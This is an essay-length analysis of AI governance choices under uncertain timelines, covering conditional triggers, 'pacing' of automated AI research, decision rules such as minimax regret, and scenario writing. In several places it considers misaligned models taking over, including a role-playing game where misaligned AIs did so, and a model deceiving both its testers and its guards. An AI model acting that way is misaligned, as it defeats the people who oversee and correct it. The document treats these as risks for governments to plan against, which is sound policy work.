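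Errors are easy enough to undo when a company can withdraw a product or a legislature can repeal a law. The University of Utah advises anyone who muddles through to expand their future options and build in points for review. Governments can follow that advice for most uses of AI, but not for an AI takeover or for model weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

According to Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, AI abilities double every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. The software figure measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a person.

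| Time to respond | Growth in software ability | Growth in cybersecurity ability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 5.3 times |
| 2 years | 11 times | 28 times |

A two-year delay is realistic, since California's law on company safety policies took effect more than two years after Anthropic published the first such policy. If AI improved four times as fast as it does now, it would improve as much during a three-month response as it now does during a one-year response. These numbers don't measure harm, because a task 28 times as long isn't 28 times as dangerous. But they suggest that a rule written for one model may have to apply to a very different one.

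Kapoor and his co-authors doubt that AI will transform the economy overnight, because organisations are slow to adopt it. That slowness gives less protection against attackers and misaligned models. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* itself notes that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A misaligned model inside an AI company would not have to wait either. The danger could also arise without a sudden leap. Plan A predicts a smooth intelligence explosion over months or years, in which each step might look small enough to deal with as it arises.

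Another objection, which Scott Alexander makes in *Introducing Plan A*, is that nobody can react well without knowing what they are aiming for, and people cannot even picture AI going well. Lindblom would answer that people discover what they want by choosing between real options. That answer works well for most policies, since voters can change their minds at the next election, but poorly for deciding what values to give a system that nobody will be able to switch off.

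### What governments improvised in 2026

The response to Mythos is the best recent evidence that governments can act quickly. Mowshowitz writes that a description of the US government's reaction would have sounded as fanciful a few months beforehand as Plan A does now, and that the episode led to real slowdowns. Krier is also somewhat encouraged that governments are already doing many things in Plan A that people had thought would never happen.

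Most of the powers involved were old, such as the export controls that made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models in June. Plan A adds that the president could commandeer a company through the Defense Production Act. It mentions these powers to reassure Krier that the plan would give the state little new power, though someone who shares his fears might be less reassured.

Governments can use existing powers quickly, but these were not written for AI, and officials can use them for other ends. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* cites the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk as a worrying example of control over what AI companies may share. The essay is much more favourable to a rumoured executive order under which companies would voluntarily submit their models for testing before release, because this would give defenders more time to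 prepare.

Preparation would have helped mainly by giving officials more precise policy options. Fist and colleagues write that the US government lacks institutions with the resources to keep up with automated AI research, let alone coordinate a slower pace. They want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, at least $84 million a year. An earlier proposal from their think tank, the Institute for Progress (IFP), would have raised CAISI's staff to 184. IFP fears that without stronger institutions, the public will demand action in a crisis and get a crude policy. Its example is a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also deprive people of the computing they need to solve other problems.

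Mowshowitz compares the situation to early 2020. Governments later closed much of the economy, paid out trillions in cash and required vaccinations, which almost nobody would have believed that January. He thinks more planning in January and February would have been extremely valuable, though most people dismissed it at the time. The comparison supports both camps. Governments improvised on a huge scale, so a lack of support now doesn't prove they will never act. But they did so after people had begun to die, and the virus killed a small percentage of those it infected.

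He also thinks that people who intend to muddle through should still work out what they could do next. Krier's view is similar. He doesn't object to preparing, only to a plan that settles too much in advance.

### Agreeing now on what would count as serious

Conditional commitments offer a middle course. Nobody has to accept a slowdown today, but everyone agrees what they will do if certain things happen.

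In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Buterin suggests that the two camps arguing about Plan A agree on a set of triggers in advance. He thinks they argue mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will advance. His tentative examples of triggers are super-pandemics, unemployment above 25% and something involving autonomous killer drones. If enough of them occurred within an agreed period, everyone would become much more open to slowing down or pausing. Both camps would sign, because sceptics expect the triggers never to occur and worried people expect that they will.

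Lindblom would recognise this deal, since the two camps agree on a policy without agreeing on why. An invented example shows how it can appeal to both. Suppose campaigners have a 20% chance of getting a slowdown through now, and would drop their campaign in return for the deal. A sceptic who thinks a slowdown would waste $1 trillion expects the campaign to cost $200 billion. If the sceptic thinks the triggers have a 5% chance of being met, the deal's expected cost is $50 billion.

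A worried person might give the triggers a 70% chance and the campaign a 20% chance. But a slowdown that starts after a super-pandemic is worth less than one that starts today. If it is worth half as much, the deal is still better than the campaign, at 35%. If it is worth a quarter as much, the deal is slightly worse, at 17.5%. The worried side should therefore care a lot about how early the triggers come, and Buterin's examples come late. In an intelligence explosion inside a company, unemployment might be one of the last things to change.

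The consequence Buterin proposes is also vague, since a government can be "more open-minded" without doing anything. He has proposed something firmer elsewhere, which Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"* describes as a 90 to 99% cut in the world's AI computing power for one to two years. If the triggers led to that, sceptics would want to check the detailed terms before agreeing.

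The Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* recommends writing a trigger into international law. The treaty's members, including at least the United States and China, would halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to loss of control. The proposal builds on an article in *Science* by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, who recommended commitments that take effect when evaluators find dangerous abilities in a model. The halt would begin earlier than under Buterin's triggers, but someone would have to decide what "too close" means.

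### Moving resources instead of stopping

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI development. IFP examined their argument and found some evidence that companies are approaching full automation of AI research. It found the risks and the case for pacing as the remedy much harder to measure. It also found the word "pacing" vague and proposed a definition.

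Under IFP's definition, experts would identify which kinds of automated AI research could be severely dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to other work. The company would keep its chips and income, and could serve more customers, work on alignment and society's defences, or develop applications such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

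This kind of pacing could still allow progress much faster than today's, since IFP would be content to prevent a jump like Mythos from happening every day. Anyone who thinks progress is already too fast will find that inadequate. But for those who doubt that an intelligence explosion is possible, the policy has almost no downside unless it turns out to be needed, and IFP hopes this will bring the two camps together.

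A company that switched half of its research chips to serving customers could switch them back in an afternoon, so inspectors would have to keep watching. Serving more customers also spreads powerful AI more widely, which makes society's defences more urgent.

### Choosing what to measure

A trigger can depend on harm that has already happened or on an ability that might lead to harm. A trigger based on ability would apply earlier, but harm is easier to agree about, and restrictions that follow it would pass the first part of the test for extraordinary measures.

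| Possible trigger | Who could check it | When it would take effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment above 25% | Government statisticians | After AI has transformed the economy | An intelligence explosion could come first |
| A super-pandemic | Public health agencies | After many deaths | People may dispute whether AI caused it |
| A model passes a test of dangerous abilities | The company or an outside evaluator | Possibly before any harm | Passing a test doesn't prove that the danger is real |
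| AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Evaluators with access to the company | While the speed-up is under way | Different measures give different answers |

Anthropic's recent progress shows how hard the last of these would be to apply. Suppose Congress had decided in 2025 to act once AI had doubled a company's pace. METR's estimate for Anthropic in autumn 2026 was 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. A rule that required evaluators to be confident that the speed-up exceeded two would not have taken effect, while one that applied unless they were confident that it was below two would have taken effect at once. Legislators would have to choose between these rules beforehand, because a company close to the threshold would have a strong incentive to argue for the first.

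Using other measures would have led to different conclusions. Employees estimated that their productivity had risen about 12-fold, far above the threshold. IFP reports that Anthropic's benchmarks placed its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while independent researchers at Epoch AI had found no recent speed-up as of August.

The evidence about research ability also conflicts. IFP describes a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time. In the first open-ended tests by Kapoor and his co-authors, leading AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. These results can both be right, because the safety project had a score that the models could try to raise, whereas a paper has to persuade experts that the question was worth asking.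 Anyone setting a threshold would need to specify which of these abilities it concerns.

An agreed trigger would also have to specify whether a forecast is enough to activate it. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028, and a simple METR model predicts that more than 99% of research tasks will be automated by 2032. A trigger based on the earlier forecast could already apply, while waiting until the automation happens might leave no time to respond. But if a forecast can activate the trigger, the choice of forecaster becomes politically contested.

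### Who judges, and who makes the companies comply

Fist and colleagues propose that CAISI write the thresholds after consulting domestic and foreign AI companies, chipmakers such as Nvidia, and independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo. CAISI would also write "if-then" commitments, say how much human supervision automated research needs, and plan how a company could move its staff and chips without going bankrupt. Some CAISI staff would work inside AI companies so that the government knew about major research projects as they happened.

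Their proposal is much weaker on what happens after a threshold is breached. A breach would trigger "consideration" of moving resources, so officials could decide to do nothing. The government would mainly use incentives, such as paying for the chips that a company's alignment team uses. A few million dollars' worth of chips is a small inducement to a company that expects to build superintelligence first. Kokotajlo's rule that companies may use only 20% of their compute for research could be a firmer consequence if it took effect at the threshold instead of immediately.

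Another weakness is the evidence that triggers depend on. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish how far they have automated their research, but wouldn't require it by law. They would limit legal duties to matters such as risk management, incidents and whistleblower protection. A company near a threshold could therefore stop publishing the figures that would show it.

Two bills in Congress would partly fill this gap. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would periodically send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They would also have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, including those involving internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, comes closer to a research threshold. It would require a company to report an internal model that showed, unprompted, that it could materially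 speed up AI research, but it would not require the company to slow down afterwards.

In 1947, according to the University of Utah's page, John Millett compared the American planning board of the Depression with the War Production Board of the Second World War. He concluded that planning is a core duty of the chief executive and that governments should not insulate it from politics as a technical profession. Fist and colleagues similarly want CAISI to have direct access to a senior White House or cabinet official, and they think only elected leaders have the legitimacy to redirect resources on this scale. This arrangement gives a warning a better chance of being heard, but it also lets a president who dislikes the warning ignore it.

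Between countries, enforcement depends on verification. Fist and colleagues say that no technology for verifying AI agreements is mature and that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on such technology. Without better tools, inspectors could confirm that a data centre was switched off much more easily than that it had moved from one kind of research to another. Fist and colleagues warn that what is called pacing could then mean pausing in practice.

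### Warning lines that people have already passed

Mowshowitz would welcome Buterin's deal if he found it credible. He asks who would make the agreement and why anyone would expect the others to honour it, given how often people have rushed past red lines they once considered obvious. Anthropic, for example, abandoned its promise to pause.

A commenter in *Debate series*, a forum discussion about pausing AI, argues more generally that triggers based on testing need more things to go right than a simple pause does. People must still care when models become dangerous, the tests must still be relevant, and the tests must work. If each of these had an independent 70% chance, the chance of all three holding would be only 34%.

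But a simple pause has to win support now, and a conditional one is easier to accept because few people would defend building a system that has just proved very dangerous. If governments had a 5% chance of agreeing to a simple pause today and a 30% chance of agreeing to a conditional one, the conditional pause would still have about a 10% chance of taking effect, twice that of the simple pause, though it would come later and perhaps too late. These numbers are also invented, but they show that the commenter's objection doesn't settle the matter.

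Buterin argues that legitimacy can address broken promises. When a trigger occurs, or fails to occur, everyone can see which camp predicted better, and that camp has a stronger claim to have its policy adopted. Many earlier red lines lacked this legitimacy because nobody had agreed beforehand what should happen if they were crossed, or because only one company had promised anything.

A law could also make stopping the default. For example, a company might need a licence for large-scale automated AI research, and the licence would lapse when an outside evaluator reported that the company had reached the threshold. The company would then have to stop unless officials renewed the licence, whereas under IFP's proposal it carries on unless officials act. Congress could still repeal such a law under pressure, but only by a public vote. A modest first step, such as an extra month of testing, would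 also be easier to carry out than a sudden halt, and would give officials some practice.

The deal would still be hard to reach. Buterin himself says it is probably naive, though he adds that he knows of no plan for superintelligence that isn't. The first conversation might start from conditions like those of the technology writer Ramez Naam. He calls Plan A a recipe for authoritarianism, but says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff, a risk of losing control and plausible antisocial aims in AI. Mowshowitz doubts it, because in his experience people who ask for such evidence change their demands when it comes. Naam would find it much harder to change his later if he named a test and a judge today.

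## What makes a plan robust when the timing is uncertain

A robust plan gives acceptable results across many possible futures, including ones its authors don't expect. It may be neither the best plan on average nor the safest in the worst case. Suppose a farmer doesn't know whether the year will be wet or dry. Rice earns $100,000 in a wet year and $10,000 in a dry one, maize earns $75,000 or $30,000, and millet earns $40,000 either way. Rice earns the most on average if wet and dry years are equally likely, and millet has the best worst case. Maize is the most robust, because it always earns within $25,000 of the best crop for that year. Rice can fall short by $30,000 and millet by $60,000.

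A government choosing a plan for superintelligence has no past data to help it estimate the timing. It has only forecasts, and forecasters disagree by more than a decade about when superintelligence will arrive.

### When AI might take over the work

Kokotajlo's median estimate for fully automated AI research is the end of 2028, which he bases on recent trends. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he also says that people who predict deep learning will stall have a terrible record. In his view, developers have overcome every barrier that sceptics named, each within a couple of years. The strongest remaining candidate for a barrier is that AI needs far more data than a person to learn the same thing. He thinks this matters less in AI research, where companies can generate huge amounts of data.

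In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040, but he also sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* sets out the reasons Erdil gave in 2025. AI had made slow progress at acting independently, using common sense and handling routine physical tasks. It could recall advanced knowledge but still fail at simple tasks that depended on context. Erdil thinks such skills are harder for AI than mathematics or coding, although people find them easier, and that evolution suggests some of them are very complex. He told Patel that year that automating literally everything a remote worker does would take about 30 years. If the 2040 estimate covers much the same work,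 his forecast has moved about 15 years closer in less than two years.

The two medians are for different events. AI could automate AI research years before it could do every other job, so Kokotajlo and Erdil could in principle both be right. But Kokotajlo expects superintelligence to follow soon after automated research, and Erdil gives only about a 20% chance of anything like that before 2029.

The best new evidence is in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), where METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

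The figure is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis because of Anthropic's redactions.

A government that relied on public models and company reports would have noticed the acceleration in AI development late. Mowshowitz grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a single jump, at Mythos, and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. Unreleased models make that argument hard to sustain. The acceleration surprised many specialists, including Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk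 report in August had understated it, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR measured the speed of progress, but estimating when superintelligence will arrive also requires knowing how much progress is left. If superintelligence was ten years away at the old pace, it would arrive in a little over five years with a constant speed-up of 1.9, about seven with 1.4, and about nine with 1.1. If the pace keeps rising, it will arrive sooner. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising, and Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts AI that improves itself without human help less than a year away. Erdil gave his median of 2040 three weeks after METR's assessment came out.

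### Whether high scores bring large effects

Richard Ngo thinks *AI 2040* accepts too readily that AI will take off sharply. He argues that AI's measured abilities have grown much faster than its effects on the world. If people 10 or 20 years ago had seen today's benchmark scores, he thinks they would have predicted a dramatically transformed world, perhaps one where AIs already held enormous political power. High scores may mislead today's forecasters about the next decade in the same way.

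Ngo offers several possible explanations. AI may rely on memory more than people do, so it performs well on tasks similar to its training and worse elsewhere. Or a few steps that AI can't yet do may delay everything else in a business. His favourite is that clever work doesn't always accumulate into progress. Psychology has attracted many brilliant researchers, but he thinks that they have made little robust progress in understanding the mind over the past few decades, and that much of their work failed to replicate. A million AI researchers might have the same trouble.

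Kokotajlo replies that he has been forecasting AI's effects on society since 2021 with fairly good results. He overestimated how much AI would be used for persuasion but underestimated AI companies' revenue and AI's contribution to economic growth. He also argues that speeding up AI research inside a company is itself a real-world effect, and probably the most important one.

Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Part of the increase in the growth rate comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so the combined rate would rise even if neither company grew faster than before.

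Ngo had already made an exception for revenue, so these figures address only part of his objection. The use of AI in research is the better reply, because an intelligence explosion requires AI to transform only one industry, which adopts AI faster than any other. But METR measured Anthropic's speed-up with benchmark scores. If those scores exaggerate what AI can do, the speed-up may be exaggerated too, so a forecaster who shares Ngo's doubts can accept the figure of 1.9 and still expect a slow takeoff.

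### Four rules for choosing

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing between strategies when the future is uncertain. In the formulas below, u(s, f) is the score of strategy s in future f, and p(f) is the probability of that future. Regret, r(s, f), is the best score any available strategy gets in future f, minus u(s, f).

| Rule | Which strategy to choose | Formula |
|---|---|---|
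| Expected value | The one with the highest average, weighted by probability | max over s of Σ p(f) × u(s, f) |
| Maximin | The one with the best worst score | max over s of [min over f of u(s, f)] |
| Minimax regret | The one with the smallest maximum regret | min over s of [max over f of r(s, f)] |
| Robust satisficing | The one that is good enough in the most futures | max over s of the number of futures where r(s, f) ≤ t |

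Expected value works well when the probabilities are reliable, as they are for an insurance company with records of thousands of house fires. With superintelligence, a plan that looks best under one guess at the probabilities could be disastrous under another guess that fits the evidence equally well.

Maximin doesn't need probabilities, but it ignores everything except the worst case, however unlikely that is. It also can't rank strategies that have the same worst case. Any plan for superintelligence could end in human extinction, so maximin alone gives no reason to prefer one plan to another.

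Minimax regret compares each plan with the best result achievable in the same future, so a plan doesn't score worse because of a disaster that nobody could have prevented. The common form of robust satisficing makes the same comparison, but someone has to choose t, the largest amount of regret that still counts as acceptable.

Robust satisficing comes from robust decision making (RDM), a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND for deep uncertainty, where people can list several plausible futures but can't say how likely each is. As Mogensen and Thorstad explain in *Tough enough?* (2022), analysts build a computer model and run it many times with different assumptions. They record how each strategy performs and look for what the failures have in common. People can then use the results to design a better strategy and test that too.

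An early study by Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes alone with carbon taxes plus subsidies for cleaner technology. They tried 1,611 combinations of assumptions about things like energy costs and how buyers learn about new technology. They worked out how likely severe climate damage would have to be for taxes plus subsidies to do better, without settling how likely it was. People who disagreed about that likelihood could then see whether their disagreement affected the choice.

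The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether robust satisficing really avoids probabilities. If analysts count the futures in which a strategy does well, they give every future the same weight, which looks like assuming that all are equally likely. They could also change the result by dividing one future into several. Mogensen and Thorstad think the worry may be answerable. They compare robust satisficing to approval voting, in which each voter supports every candidate who is good enough and the one with the most support wins. They also point out that the method is too new for anyone to know whether it leads to better long-term decisions.

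A more practical difficulty is that we have no historical data for testing a model of an intelligence explosion. Robalino and Lempert could at least require their model to reproduce 50 years of economic growth.

### A worked example

The scores below are illustrative, with 100 as the best possible result, and assume that each strategy is carried out as intended. The scores for arrival in 2030 loosely follow Lifland's estimates of the chance of avoiding an AI takeover. The scores for arrival after 2045 are invented, on the assumption that restrictions adopted now would have large drawbacks and prevent little if the danger were that far off. No strategy scores 100 in that case, because superintelligence would still be dangerous when it arrived.

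| Strategy | Arrival around 2030 | Arrival after 2045 | Average, if both are equally likely | Worst score | Largest regret | Futures with regret of 25 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified slowdown | 70 | 55 | 62.5 | 55 | 35 | 1 |
| Domestic regulation with triggers | 45 | 85 | 65 | 45 | 25 | 2 |
| Voluntary commitments | 35 | 88 | 61.5 | 35 | 35 | 1 |
| Ad hoc response | 25 | 90 | 57.5 | 25 | 45 | 1 |

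Domestic regulation has the highest average score and the smallest maximum regret. It falls 25 points short of the verified slowdown if superintelligence comes early and five points short of the ad hoc response if it comes late. If a regret of up to 25 points is acceptable, domestic regulation is the only strategy that qualifies in both cases. Under maximin, the verified slowdown is the best choice because it has the highest worst score, 55.

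If the chance of early arrival rises from 50% to 60%, the slowdown's average rises to 64 and domestic regulation's falls to 61, so the slowdown becomes the best plan by expected value. The slowdown has the highest average when the chance is above about 55%, domestic regulation when it is between roughly 23% and 55%, voluntary commitments when it is between about 17% and 23%, and the ad hoc response when it is lower than that. The results under the other rules don't change, because those rules don't use the probability.

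On these scores, anyone who shares Kokotajlo's forecast would probably choose the slowdown. Erdil's 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 falls in the narrow range where voluntary commitments score best, but adding even four percentage points to cover the following year or two would make domestic regulation his best option. The example also leaves out 2030 to 2045, where much of his remaining probability falls. A fuller analysis would include arrival in the late 2030s, by which time a government that began with regulation might have had time to negotiate a treaty.

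The rules that don't use probabilities are sensitive to other choices, such as how much regret is acceptable. If the limit were 20 points instead of 25, every strategy would pass in exactly one future, and robust satisficing couldn't distinguish between them. If it were 35, three of the four would pass in both futures.

Minimax regret also has the problem that adding an option it rejects can change which plan it selects. Suppose someone adds a global halt to the table, with a score of 90 if superintelligence comes early and 20 if it comes late. The halt's maximum regret is 70, the highest of any option, so the rule rejects it. But the halt raises the best achievable score for 2030 from 70 to 90, which raises domestic regulation's maximum regret to 45 while the slowdown's stays at 35, so the slowdown now wins. Someone who wanted a particular result could therefore get it by choosing which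 alternatives to list.

### Easy or hard alignment

A plan can fail for reasons other than timing. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) compares three strategies under different assumptions about how soon advanced AI arrives and how hard it is to align. It defines advanced AI as systems that can fully replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically important task.

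In "cooperative development", national and international rules favour trustworthy developers, who use aligned AI to defend society against dangerous AI. In "strategic advantage", which is close to a national project, the United States or a group of allies takes over AI development and tries to win. A "global moratorium" slows or stops the most advanced AI development everywhere.

| Time until advanced AI | Alignment easy | Alignment moderately hard | Alignment very hard |
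|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if time is extremely short | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development with better oversight, or strategic advantage | Moratorium |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

In this scheme, alignment is easy if present training methods are enough, and very hard if it needs fundamentally new methods or is impossible. If it is very hard and time is short, it no longer matters who builds advanced AI first, because any such AI would turn against its makers. Martin and colleagues call this a "suicide race". If alignment is very hard but advanced AI is more than 20 years away, they still prefer cooperative development, because researchers might find a safer kind of AI and a moratorium could come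 too soon to be useful.

Kokotajlo's forecast belongs in the table's top row and Erdil's median of 2040 in the middle one. Their disagreement matters a great deal if alignment is easy, but if it is very hard, the recommended plan in both rows is a moratorium.

A government using the table needs to know which cell describes its situation. One reader objected that even a modest chance that alignment is hard should favour a moratorium, because a misaligned superintelligence would do much more harm than a delay. A co-author replied that the recommendations are conditional, and agreed that a moratorium would probably do better in a calculation that allowed for uncertainty. But he added that countries might attempt a moratorium, fail, and lose the time in which careful developers could have built defences.

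The comparison also assumes that all three strategies are possible and that the reader starts with no preference between them. Plan A does not fit any of the three exactly. Like a moratorium, it slows AI down by international agreement, but like cooperative development, it keeps many companies working under shared rules.

### Half-finished plans and changes of course

Few governments carry out a plan completely, so a plan needs to be useful even when only part of it is implemented. Greenblatt says that Plan A is "reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation", in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes. He thinks its core, verification and very strong transparency, would achieve a fair amount without the rest. If the United States and China opened their data centres to each other but never agreed on a ceiling, each would at least know how fast the other was moving. Which parts they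 carry out also matters. In one of the role-playing games that Kokotajlo's team ran, the players limited compute without transparency, and misaligned AIs eventually took over.

A half-finished moratorium could be worse than none. Martin and colleagues warn that it might slow the most careful developers the most. Suppose it halves the pace of a careful company that is six months ahead, but slows a careless rival by only 10%. Each year, the careful company makes six months' worth of normal progress and the rival makes nearly 11, so the lead disappears in about 15 months.

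Strategies also differ in how easily a government can leave them. Martin and colleagues find cooperative development the most flexible, because a government can tighten its rules step by step until they amount to a moratorium. Turning a national race into cooperation is much harder, since other countries will have responded by racing too. Leaving a moratorium may be possible, but if chips have kept improving, AI could advance very quickly once the ban ends. Martin and colleagues suggest that a government in doubt start with the more flexible strategy, if circumstances allow.

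That condition is hard to meet. Flexibility has value only if a government learns something in time and acts on it. If a treaty takes two years to negotiate and the warning comes 18 months before superintelligence, the government can no longer use the option it kept open. The paper excludes cooperative development when time is very short, because the temptation to race is then too strong.

A robust plan also has to withstand cheating. *AI 2040* considers a covert project with about a thirtieth of the leading companies' compute. On the AI Futures Project's estimate of how compute affects research, this would make an intelligence explosion about 14 times slower. Plan A makes the legal projects only about six times slower than a race would, so they would stay ahead of a cheater that started level with them. A halt doesn't give this protection, and Plan A loses it in the mid-2030s, when its ceiling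 stops rising. A covert project would also move faster than this estimate if it learned from published research.

### Concentrated power and backups

A national project would create a new danger if superintelligence came late. A government that took control of the country's leading laboratories in 2029, expecting to win within two years, might still control them in 2045. By then, four presidential elections would have taken place while the president controlled the most capable AI. The project would also have sped up competition with China without giving the United States a decisive advantage any sooner, which is why Martin and colleagues advise against starting one early. Plans that leave several companies competing under public rules carry less of this risk, whenever superintelligence arrives.

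A plan that splits the work between companies can still have a single point of failure, meaning one mistake that defeats everything. Under Google's safety plan of April 2025, developers try to keep a model from pursuing misaligned aims and, as a second line of defence, try to limit the harm if it does so anyway. If the first defence failed 20% of the time and the second 30%, and the failures were independent, both would fail 6% of the time. But if the same error caused both failures, for example because a model deceived both the people testing it and the people guarding it, both could fail up to 20% of the time.

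Plan A has many separate safeguards against cheating but fewer against a shared error of judgement by the officials who approve new models. Marius Hobbhahn, quoted by Mowshowitz, first thought that too many unlikely things had to go right. On reflection, he decided that the problem was hard and that this was the best plan available. Tyler John had the same first reaction and still wants "more nimble plans", although he is working on the technology that Plan A needs to verify compliance. That work would also be useful for a halt or a more modest treaty, even if Plan A failed.

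### The price if superintelligence is far off

Mowshowitz, who expects superintelligence soon, writes that people who don't should oppose Plan A and say so plainly. If they are right, the world would pay for inspections, give governments new powers and restrict research because of a danger that didn't yet exist. Domestic rules with triggers would be less burdensome in that case, because most of their restrictions would never take effect.

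A slowdown might be less burdensome than it seems, though, because a ceiling on AI ability holds companies back only if they would otherwise exceed it. If AI is naturally slow to improve, the two governments could raise the ceiling at about the rate companies were progressing anyway, and the main drawbacks would be the inspections and the loss of trade secrets. MIRI's draft halt, by contrast, would restrict companies from the first day however fast AI would otherwise improve, because its training limit is below what they already use.

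If the slowdown's score for late arrival in the worked example were 70 instead of 55, its average at even odds would be 70, five points above domestic regulation's. Its maximum regret would be the lowest, at 20, and its worst score would still be the highest. It would be the best choice under every rule except robust satisficing with an allowance of 25, where it would tie with domestic regulation. Someone unsure about the timing might therefore learn more by studying the downsides of a slowdown when progress is slow than by refining a forecast.

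### Testing a plan by writing a scenario

Planners have no reliable model for simulating a policy's effects, but they can test the policy by writing a detailed story in which governments adopt it, as the AI Futures Project recommends in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. At each step, the writer asks what would happen next and whether anyone in the story has a reason to act differently. If the writer can't produce a plausible story in which the policy solves the main problem, the policy probably needs more work.

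Writing a scenario can show that a proposal has little content. Many people like the sound of democratic, multinational AI development, but to write a scenario about it they have to say who would do what. Writing one can also reveal a bad analogy. A writer who proposes retraining workers, as governments have done after earlier waves of automation, will reach a point in the scenario where AI can do the new jobs too.

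Some policies don't address the main danger. Suppose a company uses an AI that may be misaligned to speed up its research 50-fold, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. A law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause might have prevented some risky releases earlier, but it wouldn't help the company decide whether to shut the system down and lose its lead. The AI Futures Project accepts that such a law could still be worthwhile as a minor part of a package.

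The method also changed the project's plan. The writers wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI became superhuman at coding, then noticed that much of the technology for verifying the agreement wouldn't exist by then. They added a crash programme to develop it, and came to see that work as more urgent in the real world too.

A reader objected that a country's interests are a poor guide to what an impulsive leader will do, and mentioned President Trump's tariffs. If a public insult could change American policy on AI, a scenario in which everyone acts sensibly would leave that out. The role-playing games may do better here because their players are real people, who sometimes lose their tempers.

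A more serious limit is that detail makes a story seem more likely than it is. Psychologists have found that people judge an event more probable when they can easily imagine it, as someone who has spent months on a scenario can. Yet each added detail makes the whole story less likely. If a scenario has 20 independent events, each with a 90% chance, the chance of all 20 happening is about 12%. Writers can also become more confident while still being confused about whatever the story skipped. The AI Futures Project considers anchoring on one scenario perhaps the biggest risk of the method, and recommends policies that would also work in many other futures.

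Writing several scenarios reduces that risk. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends it because neither AI experts nor forecasting methods reliably predict how AI will develop. The Centre for Future Generations wrote five scenarios, each with two endings, for *The future of AI*. The scenarios vary in whether AI research speeds itself up or levels off, and in whether one developer dominates or many compete.

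In one of these stories, AI does damage even though progress seems slow. AI appears to reach a plateau in 2026 and 2027. A company then releases a capable model that anyone can download, with protections against misuse. By December 2027 a group of researchers has removed the protections, and criminals use the model to attack shops, logistics companies and local governments. In 2028 the United States, the EU and China ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the model used in the attacks can't be recalled. The main provisions of Plan A wouldn't have prevented this unless regulators had also controlled what companies could release. An ad hoc response would have come only after the attacks, as the ban did. Better computer security would have helped whether or not superintelligence was near.

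## How far political feasibility should decide the choice

The worked example above assumed that governments and companies carry out whichever strategy they choose. But somebody first has to persuade them to choose it, and even Plan A's authors think its adoption is unlikely. Many people conclude that reformers should drop unlikely plans and improve likely ones. Whether they are right depends on how likely governments or companies are to adopt a plan, how much extra effort would change that likelihood, and how much good the plan would do.

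A plan's chance of being adopted matters most to people who want to improve the plan, because an improvement only helps if someone adopts it. The value of campaigning for a plan is the increase in that chance multiplied by how much better the plan is than what would otherwise happen, whatever the chance was to begin with. A plan with a 5% chance can therefore be a poor one to refine but a good one to campaign for, if a campaign can raise the chance to 6%. In practice, though, whatever makes a plan unlikely often makes it hard to promote as well.

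### What one percentage point is worth

Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under his Plan A, a ten-year international slowdown, and at about 45% under his Plan D, in which a small team does what it can inside a company racing its rivals. If a campaign made Plan A one percentage point more likely and Plan D one point less likely, the overall risk would fall by 0.38 points, which is 1% of the 38-point difference between the plans. In July 2026, Greenblatt gave the similar Plan D in *AI 2040* a 28% chance of happening. At that likelihood, a safety team would reduce the overall risk by the same amount if it cut the risk under Plan D from 45% to 43.6%.

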